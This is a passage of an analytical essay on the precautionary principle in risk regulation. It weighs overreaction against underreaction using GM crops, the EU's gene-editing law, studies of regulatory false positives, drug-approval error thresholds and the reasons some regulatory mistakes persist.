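In autumn 2026, ISAAA and the pesticide and seed industry's Philippine association organised a workshop for judges, whose participants included representatives of the Supreme Court. Judges need to understand the science, but people who distrust the industry are unlikely to be reassured when judges hear it from one side's allies while a case is pending.

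### Taleb's argument about ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on extreme events, raised a different objection with Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), they accept that precaution should not apply to most risks and reserve it for ruin, meaning harm that is total, irreversible and able to spread through a whole system.

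Ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails there because small chances accumulate. If a practice has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over a long enough period ruin becomes almost certain, and no earlier benefit makes up for it, so for this one class of harm they in effect adopt the strong form's threshold of zero.

Taleb and his co-authors think GM crops pose a risk of ruin by this test, but nuclear power does not. A nuclear accident poisons one region, and engineers can put some bound on the damage. GM crops are different, they argue, because plants reproduce and spread, a few varieties can cover much of the world within years, and food supplies everywhere depend on these crops. They also argue that traditional breeding makes small changes that fail locally, whereas genetic engineers make large changes and release them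 everywhere at once. Twenty safe years would prove little, in their view, because short records usually miss rare disasters.

Biologists dispute the inference that GM crops could cause ruin because they can spread. Genes cross between species in nature, and cultivated sweet potatoes carry bacterial genes that they acquired naturally. Irradiated seeds often contain many more genetic changes than GM seeds, and breeders can't predict those changes. Crops also tend to do badly outside fields, because breeders have selected them to depend on farmers. Michael Crawley and colleagues (2001) planted GM and ordinary versions of four crops in wild habitats in Britain and followed them for ten years. The GM plants were no more invasive or persistent than the others.

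Taleb's worry about uniformity is better founded. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most farmers had planted hybrids that shared one vulnerability. Conventional breeders had created those hybrids, however, so the danger comes from planting the same thing everywhere, and banning genetic engineering would not remove it. The high-yielding wheats of the 1960s also spread across whole countries within a few years. If an unknown but nonzero chance of ruin is enough to ban a seed, those wheats should have been banned too.

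A genetically modified plant can spread irreversibly without causing ruin. In Oregon, a herbicide-tolerant grass for golf courses escaped from trial plots around 2003, and nobody has managed to eradicate it, but it is a nuisance along irrigation ditches rather than a catastrophe. The ruin argument applies better to organisms designed to spread on their own through wild populations, such as insects carrying a "gene drive", than to maize that farmers buy and sow each year.

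### The EU's new law

By 2010 the European Commission had reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The 1998 pause was defensible, since the crops were new and Europe lost little by waiting. After 2010 the EU's own evidence no longer supported treating GM crops so differently, and its cultivation policy from then on can fairly be called an overreaction.

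The European Parliament partly changed course on 17 June 2026, when it approved rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques", mainly gene editing. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents these techniques as a way to develop crops that resist pests and a changing climate. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding will count as conventional once regulators verify them, though seed bags must carry a label. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the existing GM rules, including national bans. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, so no earlier than 2028.

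This moves the EU towards judging the plant instead of the method, but older kinds of GM crop gain nothing from it. Shaw (2026), in *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation*, notes that plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the lighter category even if they meet its other conditions. There is a reasonable case for excluding herbicide tolerance, given the resistant weeds and herbicide drift. But the EU has also kept insect resistance under the stricter rules, although it is the trait with the best evidence of benefit, including the Bangladeshi trial.

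Consumer and organic farming groups still think the law loosens the rules too much. Food Ingredients First's *EU Parliament's environmental committee backs trilogue deal on New Genomic Techniques* reports that they warned of weaker tracing and safeguards before a committee backed the deal by 47 votes to 31. Officials can withdraw a plant that later causes problems only if they know where it went. The law partly addresses this concern with a public database of the lightly regulated varieties.

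## Attempts to measure which error is more common

People remember the five cases because each one supports someone's argument, so even a perfect account of them could not show how often governments overreact or underreact. A few researchers have tried to measure this by collecting cases more systematically.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. To test this claim, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner later presented the results in their chapter for the European Environment Agency.

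They compared each claim with the conclusions of international bodies such as WHO, or of national agencies and journals where no international review existed. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They defined high confidence as 67% or more. Their list sorts the cases as follows:

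| Category | Cases | Reason for the category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one hazard and ignored others | Nuclear power |
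| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Removing one danger may create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both conditions hold | Saccharin |

Critics had also listed ozone depletion and GM crops as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner classed ozone depletion as a real risk and GM crops as undecided.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats. American regulators proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the cancer came from a process peculiar to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner think the label was reasonable in 1977, because nobody could have known that the result would not apply to people.

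Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it for some foods in 1963, but withdrew permission for canned bacon in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved little more until the 1980s, after a WHO review had found the method safe. Hansen and Tickner say the delay did consumers little harm, since better hygiene could have achieved the same result. This understates the harm, since hygiene was evidently not solving the problem. They themselves cite an estimate that food poisoning was costing the United States up to $5.3 billion a year. Their stronger argument is that many shoppers avoided irradiated food even when it was legal.

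The other two false positives are the 1976 swine flu programme and a 1971 decision by the Department of Agriculture to have farmers plant extra maize in case a fungus, the southern corn leaf blight, caused heavy damage again. The fungus returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In both cases the government was preparing for a natural hazard, so only saccharin and food irradiation involved restrictions on a technology.

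### What the definition leaves out

Hansen and Tickner's definition covers only cases where the suspected risk did not exist. It therefore excludes spending too much on a real but small hazard, which is also overreaction. For example, it would exclude the American arsenic limit that Sunstein discussed, however few lives the limit saved, because arsenic is poisonous.

Hansen and Tickner reject the claim that Americans overreacted to nuclear power, because a major accident could release a great deal of radiation and because nuclear power produces waste and expensive electricity. They also say the American halt was never a formal ban, so it would fail their test for a false positive anyway. They are right that financial problems stopped many reactor orders, but expensive electricity is not a hazard, and critics blame regulation for part of the expense. They also do not weigh the deaths from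 the coal that replaced reactors. By their definition, even Germany's closure of working reactors could not be a false positive, although it probably cost far more than it saved.

Their standard of proof also makes a low count more likely. Reviews of mobile phones mostly found no danger within ten years of use, but the case stayed undecided because few studies covered longer use. Scientists rarely establish that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 undecided cases proved to be needless regulation, the count would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

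Neither percentage is an error rate, because the 88 cases are complaints about regulation and nobody knows how many precautionary rules drew no complaint. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but nobody has counted the false negatives in a comparable way.

They also suggest that regulators have tried harder to avoid false positives than false negatives. If so, false positives may be rare because regulators seldom acted on weak evidence. They would become more common if regulators began to act on it, just as a lower threshold flagged more benign tumours in the ovarian cancer example. The small number of past false positives is therefore a weak reason to dismiss concern about future ones, as Hansen and colleagues did in 2007.

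### Cox's objection

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objects that the 88-case study classified many uncertain risks as real. He says it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. For dioxin, a toxic by-product of some chemical manufacturing, he says the study counted assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence of a real risk.

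Times Beach, Missouri, is a good test because Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. A contractor had sprayed the town's roads with waste oil containing dioxin, and in 1983 the federal government decided to buy out the whole town. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes the most toxic form of dioxin as a human carcinogen. But the federal soil limit assumed that toddlers might swallow 10 grams of soil a day, while later studies found that most swallow a small fraction of one gram. Vernon Houk, the health official who had recommended the evacuation, said in 1991 that it seemed to have been unnecessary. Cox is right about this case, because the hazard was real but the exposure was largely assumed.

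He would be wrong about others in the same category. Critics were still calling ozone depletion an exaggerated scare in 1994, years after researchers had measured the Antarctic hole and traced it to chlorine. The evidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer is also strong.

Cox's objection would move unproven risks to the undecided cases and would not by itself add to the four false positives. If a quarter of the 28 "real" risks moved, the undecided cases would rise from 32 to 39, and the largest possible share of false positives would rise from 41% to 49%. The objection makes the count less certain but does not show that overreaction was common.

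### Drawing risks at random

Researchers can avoid much of the argument over which cases to include by choosing them at random. One group did this to find out whether Europe or the United States regulates more cautiously. The political scientist David Vogel had argued from prominent cases that the United States was stricter until about 1990 and Europe afterwards.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues collected almost 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004.

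The two sides were equally strict throughout on 33 of the 100 risks, though the researchers had found no information on regulation for 12 of these. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14. Only five showed the full reversal that Vogel described. Fabry and Garbasso's *The Reality of Precaution* (2014), a summary of the group's 2011 book of the same name, describes precaution as occasional and selective on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, Europe was stricter on GM food, and the United States on tobacco smoke and fine particles in the air.

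*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) attributes the disagreement to Vogel's choice of cases. They argue that generalisations based only on conspicuous risks do not hold for other risks. The five famous cases are also conspicuous ones, so generalising from them has the same problem.

The random sample cannot show which error is more common, because Hammitt and colleagues did not judge whether any rule was right. Two governments with equally strict rules may both have overreacted. The scores also cover only the rules as written, not their enforcement, and weight trivial and deadly risks equally.

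### Forecast costs and actual costs

Regulators decide using forecasts of what a rule will cost, so forecasts that consistently erred in one direction would push them towards either overreaction or underreaction. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later findings for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

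Overestimating the cost of a rule clearly makes the threshold for action too high only when the error is in the cost per unit of pollution removed. In the invented example with losses of 80 and 250, p* is 24%. If restricting actually costs only 40 and the benefit is unchanged, p* should be 40/290, or about 14%. But Harrington and colleagues found that many of the errors concerned quantity. Some firms did not comply, or pollution would have been lower than expected even without the rule, so the rule removed less pollution than planned and its benefits were probably smaller too. If cost and benefit both fall by half, p* is 40/(40 + 125), which is still 24%. Errors in the cost per unit also happened, often because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had expected, as the electronics firms did when they gave up CFCs.

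Averaging ratios can also make forecasts look more biased than they are. Suppose regulators forecast a cost of 100 for each of two rules, and the real costs turn out to be 50 and 200. The forecasts are 2 and 0.5 times the real costs, and the average of 1.25 looks like overestimation. But the regulators underestimated the total cost, which was 250 rather than the 200 they forecast.

There is little evidence because governments seldom measure what a rule cost after it takes effect. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on published studies of 13 major EPA rules.

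Another approach is to compare rules with one another. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for different measures. The estimates varied enormously, and controls on toxic substances typically cost far more per year of life saved than medical care. This spread suggests that a society can overreact to some risks while underreacting to others. In a hypothetical case, $10 million would save 2 years of life through a rule that costs $5 million per year saved, but 200 years through a treatment that costs $50,000 per year saved.

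Such comparisons miss some benefits because they count years of life saved. Removing lead from petrol, for example, mainly protected children's intelligence, which would barely affect the count.

### Pricing both errors in drug approval

Drug approval is the field where researchers can best estimate the harm from both errors, because the designers of a drug trial choose its error rates in advance. Trials test for benefit, not harm, so a false positive is an ineffective drug that passes, which is an underreaction to the drug's risks. A false negative is an effective drug that fails, which is an overreaction. By convention, designers set the chance that an ineffective drug passes at 2.5%, whatever the disease.

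Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate what that chance should be for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. They assume even odds that a new drug works or does nothing except cause side effects. They measure losses in health, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. The loss from taking a useless drug, c₁, is 0.07 per patient, their estimate of the average harm from medical treatment. The loss from being denied a good drug, c₂, is the severity of the disease:

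c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

At the end of a trial, statisticians compute a score that measures how much better the treated patients did than the others, in units of the random variation to be expected. A useless drug scores about 0 on average and a good one scores d, which grows with the number of patients. Regulators approve the drug if it scores above a bar, λ. Raising the bar keeps out more useless drugs but also more good ones. For a trial of a given size, the expected loss is smallest when

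λ = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

If the two losses are equal, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is halfway between the two average scores. The threshold falls as the disease becomes more severe.

Montazerhodjat and Lo choose the size of the trial as well. A bigger trial makes fewer mistakes, but it gives more people a drug that may be useless and delays a good drug for everyone else. For pancreatic cancer the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.83, so

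λ = 2.83/2 − ln(0.71/0.07)/2.83 ≈ 0.60

A useless drug would clear that bar more than a quarter of the time. With unrounded inputs, Montazerhodjat and Lo get these results:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | American patients | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1 million | 5.1% |
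| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 8.9 million | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% |

Someone dying of pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a useless drug and much to gain from an effective one. A man with prostate cancer usually has effective treatments and many years ahead of him, so side effects matter more. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates that the optimal limit on a trial's chance of a false positive is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

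Whether the 2.5% convention is too strict overall depends on whether one counts diseases or patients. It is stricter than the best figure for 20 of the 25 diseases. But it is too lax for the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease and account for about three-quarters of the patients, counting people once for each disease they have.

The results for severe diseases depend heavily on c₂. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it equal to the whole burden of the disease, which assumes that an effective drug would remove all of it, and few cancer drugs do. If a drug relieved only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c₂ would be about 0.07, and the optimal chance of approving a useless drug in a trial of the same size would fall from 28% to about 8%. That is still more than three times the convention, so their conclusion for the deadliest diseases still holds, but by a much smaller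 margin.

### Errors that nobody sees

Outside drug trials, researchers can only list the errors that somebody noticed, and people disagree about which kind is easier to notice. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary that cites Montazerhodjat and Lo, argues that the FDA leans towards delay because newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". The European Environment Agency argued the opposite in its 2001 volume of *Late lessons*, saying that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later.

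Both can be right, because the visibility of a harm depends on how it affects people. Doctors noticed Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976 because it was rare and sudden and followed an injection. Lead lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, a loss no parent could have identified. A company knows what a ban costs it, but a Bangladeshi farmer does not know how much larger the harvest would have been with a seed that was never sold.

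Successful precautions are also hard to identify. When a restriction prevents harm, the danger can later look as if it was never real. A list of supposed false alarms may therefore include some of regulators' best decisions.

The people who compile and judge these cases usually have a view on precaution. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, several of them by writers who thought the public worried too much. Hansen and Tickner judged the cases for a collection with the opposite outlook. One of its chapters, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests. When the editors of the 2001 volume invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, they received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies claim over-regulation as a deliberate tactic.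 Leaked documents support this in some cases, but they don't show that any particular complaint is false.

If governments had made 100 errors of each kind, and researchers had noticed 60 of the underreactions and 10 of the overreactions, the published record would show six times as many underreactions even though the two were equally common. Nobody knows what share of each kind researchers actually notice. A random sample like Hammitt's would avoid most of this problem if researchers also judged how each decision turned out, but there seems to be no such study.

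## Why some mistakes lasted longer than others

The American government suspended its swine flu vaccinations after ten weeks, but it took half a century to restrict leaded petrol. Errors do more harm the longer they last, so how long each one took to correct affects which was worse. The table lists the year of the first credible warning for each underreaction and the year the restriction or programme began for each overreaction. Pandemics and nuclear power have two rows each because each involved two quite different decisions.

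| Case | Start | Correction | Estimated harm | What ended the error | How contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (underreaction) | 1922 | US rule of 1973, upheld in 1976; last country stopped in 2021 | A few IQ points each for millions of children; deaths uncertain | A lawsuit, new evidence on dust, catalytic converters | Little, except over the 1926 decision |
| CFCs (underreaction) | 1974 | Treaty of 1987, full phase-out agreed in 1990 | No estimate for the delay; hundreds of millions of extra American skin cancers with no treaty at all | Better models, the ozone hole, substitutes | Moderately: some call the response fast |
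| Pandemic preparedness (underreaction) | 2016 at the latest | Partial, from 2020 | Almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020–21, many of them unavoidable; over 20,000 in England from a week's delay | COVID-19 itself | Little over the error, much over the avoidable share |
| Swine flu vaccination (overreaction) | March 1976 | December 1976 | About 20 deaths, 400–450 cases of paralysis or weakness, over $200 million | Side effects and the absence of an epidemic | Moderately: the decision had defenders |
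| American reactor rules (overreaction) | Around 1970 | Under revision since 2025 | 141 million years of life in one draft study, probably far too high | Not over | Heavily |
| German reactor closures (overreaction) | 2011 | None | €3–8 billion a year; about 1,100 deaths a year in an earlier draft | Not over | Moderately |
| GM crops in the EU (overreaction) | 1998 | Partial: law approved in 2026, in use from 2028 at the earliest | None for Europe alone; bans worldwide cost nearly 7% of cropland | Gene editing; older GM crops remain restricted | Less for the years after 2010 |

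Nobody can rank the cases by the harm column, because the units differ and converting IQ points, years of life and cropland into money would mean choosing prices that people dispute. The figures also measure different things. The 15 million deaths are the pandemic's whole toll, including people whom no preparation could have saved. The skin cancer figure compares the ozone treaty with no treaty and covers Americans born over 210 years. The German figure compares closing the reactors with keeping them open, which is the comparison the threshold formula needs, but it is a yearly rate, while most of the others are totals.

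The correction dates record when governments changed the rules, which can be long before the harm ends. Antarctic ozone will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s or 2070s, whereas the vaccination program stopped doing harm within weeks of its suspension.

### Lifting a restriction and undoing harm

Advocates of caution often argue that a government can always lift a restriction, but nobody can undo the harm a dangerous technology has done. Some cases support this argument. American regulators lifted their pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after ten days, while chlorine from old CFCs will go on destroying ozone for decades.

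The German reactor closures fit this claim badly. Operators have been dismantling the reactors, so repealing the phase-out law would not bring them back. Coal plants replaced the reactors, and the deaths this has already caused are as irreversible as deaths in a nuclear accident. The claim also assumes that governments lift mistaken restrictions, but the EU took 28 years to relax its rules on engineered plants, and then only for some of them.

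Most of the harm from a restriction stops soon after repeal if the technology is still available, but a long-lived pollutant keeps doing damage after a ban.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighs lasting pollution, which is a reason to act early, against compliance spending that firms cannot recover, which is a reason to wait. In his model, the damage per unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and the government chooses when to make a single payment that permanently stops emissions.

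Without uncertainty, it should act when the value of the damage prevented reaches the cost of stopping. With uncertainty, it should wait until the damage is larger than that by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the damage has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the discount rate and σ is how much the damage typically varies in a year. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the expected damage is twice the cost. With σ at 10%, the factor is about 1.4.

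The result depends on the money being unrecoverable, so it applies to a utility that must buy new equipment but hardly to a ban on a seed that nobody has planted. The economist Sims writes in a seminar abstract that this reason to wait, which he attributes partly to political inflexibility, often outweighs the effect of irreversible environmental damage. On that reasoning, a restriction that legislators will find hard to repeal needs stronger evidence at the start. People usually draw the opposite conclusion from the claim that restrictions are reversible.

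### How long the harm lasts

In Pindyck's model, the case for acting also depends on how long a pollutant persists. If the damage has no trend, the yearly damage per unit that justifies action is proportional to r + δ, where r is the discount rate and δ is the share of the pollutant that disappears each year. At a 4% discount rate, r + δ is 0.05 for a gas like CFC-12, which loses about 1% a year, and 0.54 for a pollutant that loses 50% a year. Other things being equal, a government should therefore act against the long-lived gas when its yearly damage per unit is about an eleventh as large.

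Mistakes do more harm when the damage persists, and the damage from CFCs will last until about eight decades after the treaty was signed. But persistence does not explain how long governments take to act. Restricting leaded petrol worked quickly, with average blood lead in Americans falling almost in step with sales, although children who had already lost IQ points did not get them back. Yet the restrictions came about fifty years after the first warnings, compared with thirteen for the CFC treaty. Lasting damage may even have helped the ozone negotiators, because it made waiting for proof harder to defend.

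### Whether evidence keeps coming in

An error should be easier to correct if people keep learning about the technology after the decision. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) use this point to argue that regulators should prefer an uncertain risk to a well-known one of the same expected size.

Suppose an established drug kills 5 patients in 100, and a new drug is equally likely to kill 1 in 100 or 9 in 100. If doctors treat 100 new patients a year, they should expect five deaths in the first year with either drug. If they use the new drug that year and learn its true risk, they can keep it if it is safer and otherwise go back to the old one. They should then expect (1 + 5)/2, or three, deaths in the second year, for a two-year total of eight instead of the ten expected with the old drug alone. A regulator who refuses the new drug because its risk is uncertain gives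 up that expected gain.

Regulators can correct a mistake early only when harm shows up quickly and somebody looks for it. Scientists kept measuring the atmosphere after 1974, and the ozone treaty's review clause let governments tighten it within three years of signing it. After 1926, by contrast, the seller of leaded petrol paid for the follow-up research, and the harm was too gradual for users to notice.

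Scientists also tend to study what they have already studied. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection, Grandjean counted articles in 78 environmental journals from 2000 to 2009. Lead had 8,926 links to articles. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA had listed as most in need of data had 352 in total, and five of them had none. Familiar methods and the pressure to publish explain much of this, and Grandjean, who has written many papers on lead, says he is part of the problem. Conflicting data can also delay the reporting of good evidence. According to Grandjean, Farman returned to Antarctica three times before he felt confident enough to report the ozone hole, because satellite data seemed to contradict him.

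European ministers were still blocking approvals of GM crops years after the European Commission's own research had found no special danger in them, so a lack of evidence does not explain the delay.

### Whether the losers are organised

Leaded petrol fits the view that mistakes last longer when the people they hurt are scattered. Refiners and the makers of the additive had lawyers and laboratories, while parents did not know that lead was harming their children. The rule restricting lead in petrol came after an environmental group sued.

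Patients can have the same effect when they organise. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of American drug regulation, describes people with AIDS as a rare group that punished the FDA for withholding drugs.

Seed companies were organised too, but this did not help them much in Europe. Pioneer still cannot sell its maize seed there, even though an EU court ruled the delay in approving it unlawful. Opponents were better organised and had public opinion on their side, since European shoppers stood to gain little from the crops.

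Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator who knows less about a product than the firm that submits it. When testing is short, bad products are more likely to win approval if they come from large firms, and good products that are rejected are more likely to come from small ones. When testing is long, both patterns reverse. Claims that regulators favour big companies or are always too cautious are therefore too general.

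### Whether substitutes exist

Ready substitutes for CFC sprays help explain why American regulators banned most of them years before they restricted CFC refrigerants. Substitutes were not enough to end the use of leaded petrol, because the companies preferred lead to the bulkier blends that also stopped engine knock.

Substitutes can also make an overreaction last longer, because they hide what people are losing. Europe had plenty of food and other ways to control pests, so few voters noticed the absence of GM crops. Germany could replace its reactors with coal and imports without blackouts, and the deaths from the added coal pollution looked like ordinary heart and lung disease.

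### Whether skills and suppliers disappear

When builders started on the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, the United States had begun few new nuclear projects for decades. Trained workers were scarce, and the cost more than doubled. A country that has lost these skills can repeal its rules and still find the technology unaffordable, which makes it look as if the rules did no harm. Regulation was only partly responsible for the lost skills, though, because weak demand and high interest rates had also stopped many reactor orders.

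Restrictions set GM crops back less because companies kept breeding them in the Americas. A country that lifts its ban can buy seed or license the genes, though breeders may need some years to move them into local varieties. Capacity can also disappear without any restriction, as some mRNA vaccine production lines did when demand fell.

### Victims whom nobody can name

Researchers have studied persistent overcaution most closely in drug regulation. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's reviews. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, which required proof of safety.

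Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A model he fitted to the years before the 1962 law, using drug sales and spending on doctors, predicted about 41 a year afterwards, so he concluded that the law had caused the whole drop. Even after subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

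A comparison with Britain offers some support, since the ratio of American to British introductions fell from 1.13 in 1960–61 to 0.52 in 1966–71. But the model rests on 15 yearly observations, and American introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. The estimate also doesn't count any harm that stricter testing prevented.

Peltzman was probably also too quick to dismiss one benefit of regulation. Using reviews by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share halved, but he did not accept this as a real decline because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Grandjean criticises environmental researchers for the same habit of treating results that just miss the customary 5% limit as evidence of no effect, which can hide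 a hazard.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA gives too much weight to the deaths a drug causes compared with those it would prevent, and that fear of blame makes this worse. Suppose a drug would save 15 dying patients in 100 and kill 10 others. A regulator who counts every death equally approves it, but one who counts each death from the drug as more than 1.5 deaths rejects it, and five more patients in 100 die than with approval.

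Henry Miller, a former FDA official, says his team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when reviews took over two and a half years on average. His supervisor agreed that the insulin was safe and effective, but refused to sign because of how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

Officials avoid errors whose victims the public would trace back to them. This fear of blame can lead them to act as well as to refuse. In 1976, it gave David Sencer and his staff a reason to vaccinate people instead of storing the vaccine.

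In 1992, 30 years after the 1962 law and 19 years after Peltzman's article, Congress corrected part of the delay in drug approval. It let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews and set target times. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and the share of new American drugs approved in the United States before any other country rose from 28% to 50%. An essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to early attempts to weigh the risks and benefits of drug regulation.

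### Doubt as a tactic

Underreactions often last because someone profits from uncertainty. Grandjean writes that people used real or alleged doubts about lead to argue against reducing it, and then called for more research. He also describes how many researchers welcomed guidelines for "Good Epidemiological Practice", then learned that industry groups had initiated them to discredit unwelcome studies. Science is vulnerable to this because careful researchers publish their own doubts, and critics can always ask for another study.

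Opponents of a technology can use doubt in the same way, asking for one more proof of safety to keep a ban in place, as the petitioners did over Golden Rice in the Philippines. The tactic works equally well for either side because it favours whatever rule is already in force.

### Old risks and new ones

The legal burden of proof often depends on whether a hazard is old or new. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argues that American law sets standards for familiar hazards but requires a licence for unfamiliar ones. An agency that sets standards has to show that a hazard is serious. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to the workplace safety agency in a 1980 case about benzene, which causes cancer. An agency that issues licences can refuse one simply because the applicant has not proved that the product is safe.

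Delay therefore benefits polluters facing a new standard but hurts companies applying for a licence. A polluter saves the cost of complying until the standard is finished, so it has a reason to go to court. An applicant loses sales and uses up part of its patent term while it waits. The expense of a licence also keeps small products off the market. If tests cost $20 million, a company will not submit a safe pesticide that would earn it $19 million. Huber adds that this expense favours very large nuclear plants, since licensing one is cheaper than licensing two of half the size.

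Whether a product needed approval before use or stayed in use until critics proved harm explains more of the table than any of the five factors does alone. Leaded petrol was new in 1923, but no federal agency had the power to license it, and by the 1970s it was established and its critics had to prove harm. Reactors and GM crops needed approval, while coal plants and irradiated seeds mostly did not. Huber, who thought regulation was holding back safer technology, gave less attention to how the same system protects old dangers. CFC sprays are an exception, since regulators banned them on fairly thin evidence even though they were an established product.

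Overreactions and underreactions can both outlast their reasons because people stop paying attention, leaving mistaken rules in place and missing rules unwritten. Among policies put to American state referendums, just under 80% of those that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Much of today's law therefore depends on old votes that could easily have gone the other way.

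### How the years change the threshold

Two entries in the table are similar enough to put into the threshold formula, because both count deaths that a different decision would have prevented. The German closures led to about 1,100 deaths a year by the earlier estimate, and the week's delay in England's lockdown to about 20,000. No government ever chose between these two errors, so the calculation only illustrates the effect of time. Suppose a regulator faces a hazard where a mistaken restriction has the German cost for T years and a mistaken delay has the English cost. Then

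p* = 1,100T / (1,100T + 20,000)

The delay is the worse error if the government corrects the restriction within about 18 years, and the restriction is worse if it lasts longer. English deaths roughly doubled with each week of delay, so a second week would have added another 40,000, for a total of 60,000:

| Years until the restriction ends | Threshold, one week's delay | Threshold, two weeks' delay |
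|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 22% | 8% |
| 18 | 50% | 25% |
| 40 | 69% | 42% |

With a two-week delay, the restriction would have to last about 55 years to do as much harm, longer than most of the reactors would have run. The second week's figure is less certain than the first week's, because people would have stayed at home without an order as deaths mounted. The German figure is probably too high, since the published version of the study lowered the total cost. If the true toll were 550 deaths a year, the restriction would take 36 years, rather than 18, to do as much harm as a one-week delay. The formula leaves out the economic costs of a lockdown and of more expensive electricity.

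Slow hazards can grow in a similar way. If American lead emissions had risen steadily from almost nothing in 1926 to 200,000 tons a year in 1973, the first ten years would account for (10/47)², or about 4.5%, of the total. Ending the emissions in 1936 would then have prevented about 95% of them, and ending them in 1951 about 72%.

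## What each side of the AI debate takes from the cases

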